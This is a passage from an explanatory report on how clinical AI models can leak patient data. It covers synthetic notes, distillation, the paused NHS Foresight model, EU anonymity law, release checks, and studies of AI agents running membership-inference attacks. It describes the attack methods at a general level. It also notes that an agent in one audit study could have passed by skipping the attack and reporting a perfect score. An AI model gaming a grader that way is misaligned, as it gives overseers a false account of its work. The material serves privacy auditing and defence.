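Synthetic notes can leak even more readily when each one is a rewrite of a real note, a one-to-one link that Delphi-2M's synthetic histories don't have. Sarkar and colleagues extracted key phrases from 4,033 real discharge summaries, had GPT-3.5 write new notes around them, and trained their billing-code classifier on the new notes. The attacker's advantage in identifying the patients behind the notes was 0.32 to 0.35, compared with 0.37 when the classifier was trained on the real notes. Cutting the number of phrases from 1,000 to 250 made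 little difference. Rewriting the notes reduced the advantage only slightly, presumably because the phrases preserved the medical facts.

### Distilling a model through public records

A hospital can also release a model that was never trained on its patients' records. Kehl and colleagues trained a "teacher" model on notes from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to identify whether a patient had cancer and whether it was progressing or responding to treatment. They then trained a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's predictions on de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, so the student's training data included none of the Dana-Farber notes. The student identified these outcomes with AUROCs above 0.90 on notes from Dana-Farber and from a cancer centre in New York.

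Its effect on privacy is much less certain. To test it, Kehl and colleagues deliberately overfitted a new teacher to 100 notes. A membership attack on this teacher reached an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82), and the same attack on its student reached 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66). But the student had failed to learn. Its outputs had settled at constant values, which are useless to both an attacker and a doctor. The test set contained only 80 notes, and the two intervals overlap. The team did not run the attack on the successful students, which other hospitals might use.

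Distillation should still give some protection, because a teacher model can pass on a memorised fact only if something in the public records prompts it to. If the teacher associates a unique sequence of admissions with one woman's HIV, and no MIMIC-IV patient has a similar sequence, its predictions will probably never reflect that association. The protection would be weaker if the hospital distilled a clinical foundation model by training the student on whole trajectories the model had generated, because some of those could contain memorised passages. Kehl and colleagues warn that distilling a language model could be riskier than distilling a classifier.

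The student also trains on real patients' records, here from MIMIC-IV, and could memorise them. Kehl and colleagues suggest strengthening the method with PATE, an existing technique in which teachers from several hospitals vote on each public record and the organiser adds noise to the result. This can provide differential privacy for the patients whose records trained the teachers, but not for the people in the public records.

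### The dispute over Foresight

NHS England paused the national version of Foresight, the largest clinical foundation model in this report, even though the model had never left NHS England's Secure Data Environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it there to predict health outcomes after the COVID-19 pandemic, and trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England.

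In June 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected to researchers using family doctors' data, collected for COVID-19 research, to train an AI model. The committee had not known about this use, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. It said that a data sharing agreement covered the work and that a group representing family doctors had reviewed the agreement.

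This was a dispute about permission. The RCGP (2025) said that doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". In July, the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it decided to allow the processing. These objections did not depend on the model having memorised anyone. The doctors could still say that nobody had asked them, even if an audit proved that Foresight had retained nothing about any patient. A model can also leak patient data when doctors have given permission for its use.

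The public statements about leakage contain opinions but no measurements. According to DESIblitz, Michael Chapman, the NHS official who oversees the data, told reporters that it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified from rich health data. He was talking about the dataset, not the model. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford called privacy in such models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted the models kept under strict NHS control.

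Knowing that someone is in a dataset this large reveals almost nothing about them, but patients with very rare disorders would still be distinctive. A disorder that affects one person in ten million would appear in only about six records. While the model stays in the secure environment, only approved researchers can query it, and NHS staff check results before release. The risk of leakage would become much more pressing if NHS England let hospitals use the model elsewhere.

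The pause has lasted more than a year. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as "currently paused" in a copy saved on 9 July 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has published little about it. In September 2025, the ICO answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the information (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

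### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has a strong reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Two things must be insignificantly likely for any person whose data went into the model:

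1. that somebody could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers
2. that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to recover personal data from a model. They judge each model separately by its design, its documentation and how well it has withstood attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. The release decision is part of this legal test, so regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use.

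The test applies to any person in the training data, so an average AUROC near 0.5 is not enough to pass it. The Boston model's results would help its developers' case, but its depression test could have missed five or six fully exposed patients out of 300. The family-practice model would almost certainly fail, because appointment reminders are easy to obtain. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Stibbe and colleagues similarly complain that neither the GDPR nor HIPAA, the American health privacy law, prescribes a standard technical test for synthetic data.

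EU law has changed since then, mostly on who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject that change. A narrower definition could make it easier to share a model with a hospital that has no means of identifying the patients. It would help much less with open weights, because some of the people who might download them will know a patient.

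The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will let approved users train algorithms on health records in secure environments, but they may take out only non-personal data. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. After that, researchers will be able to take a trained model out of these environments only if it counts as anonymous.

### Checking a model before it leaves

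Staff at secure research environments check tables and graphs before releasing them and refuse, for instance, a count based on only a few people. They cannot check a model's 49.5 million weights in the same way. A British project called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) has developed software for checking both kinds of output. For tables, it applies the environment's rules as the researcher produces each result, flags any problems and leaves the decision to a human checker.

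The SACRO-ML tools check a model for risky settings and structural problems, then run simulated attacks, including LiRA, to estimate how well an outsider could infer membership or a missing attribute. Some types of model are unsafe by construction because they store training records. A nearest-neighbour classifier contains its entire training set, and a support vector machine usually keeps some of its training records. A decision tree with a branch for a single patient may reveal that patient's outcome.

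These tools suit classifiers better than models of patient trajectories, which a checker would also want to test for reproduction of records. Held-out patients and random labels must be in place before training starts, so a checker who first sees the model when it is ready to leave the secure environment is too late to ask for them. Secure environments could make both a condition of data access.

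Many hospitals lack the staff to run attacks. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a trained model, a dataset and written instructions, and had to run four security tests and report a combined score. One test was membership inference, and the others covered calibration and resistance to altered inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of about $12 and $8 respectively. The older GPT-4o completed 11, and in most of its failed runs it stopped before writing a report.

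The agents' instructions included pseudocode for every attack, and their targets were simple classifiers for breast cancer and deaths in intensive care. The study is especially weak evidence about whether agents can find privacy leaks, because none of the six targets leaked much. The correct scores for resistance to membership inference were all between 0.965 and 1. The marking scheme accepted any answer within 0.10, so an agent that skipped the attack and reported a perfect 1 would have passed on all six. A better trial would include a model with a known leak, such as one overtrained on 1,000 patients, to test whether the agents could find it.

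Agents can also invent attacks. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026), they repeatedly proposed ways to score membership, wrote and tested the code, and stored the results for the next round. Their attacks matched or beat the best existing ones in one setting with language models and one with models that combine images and text. Nobody appears to have tried this on patient trajectories. A hospital could run such a search on its own model before release, but anyone who downloads the weights can run one later with better agents.
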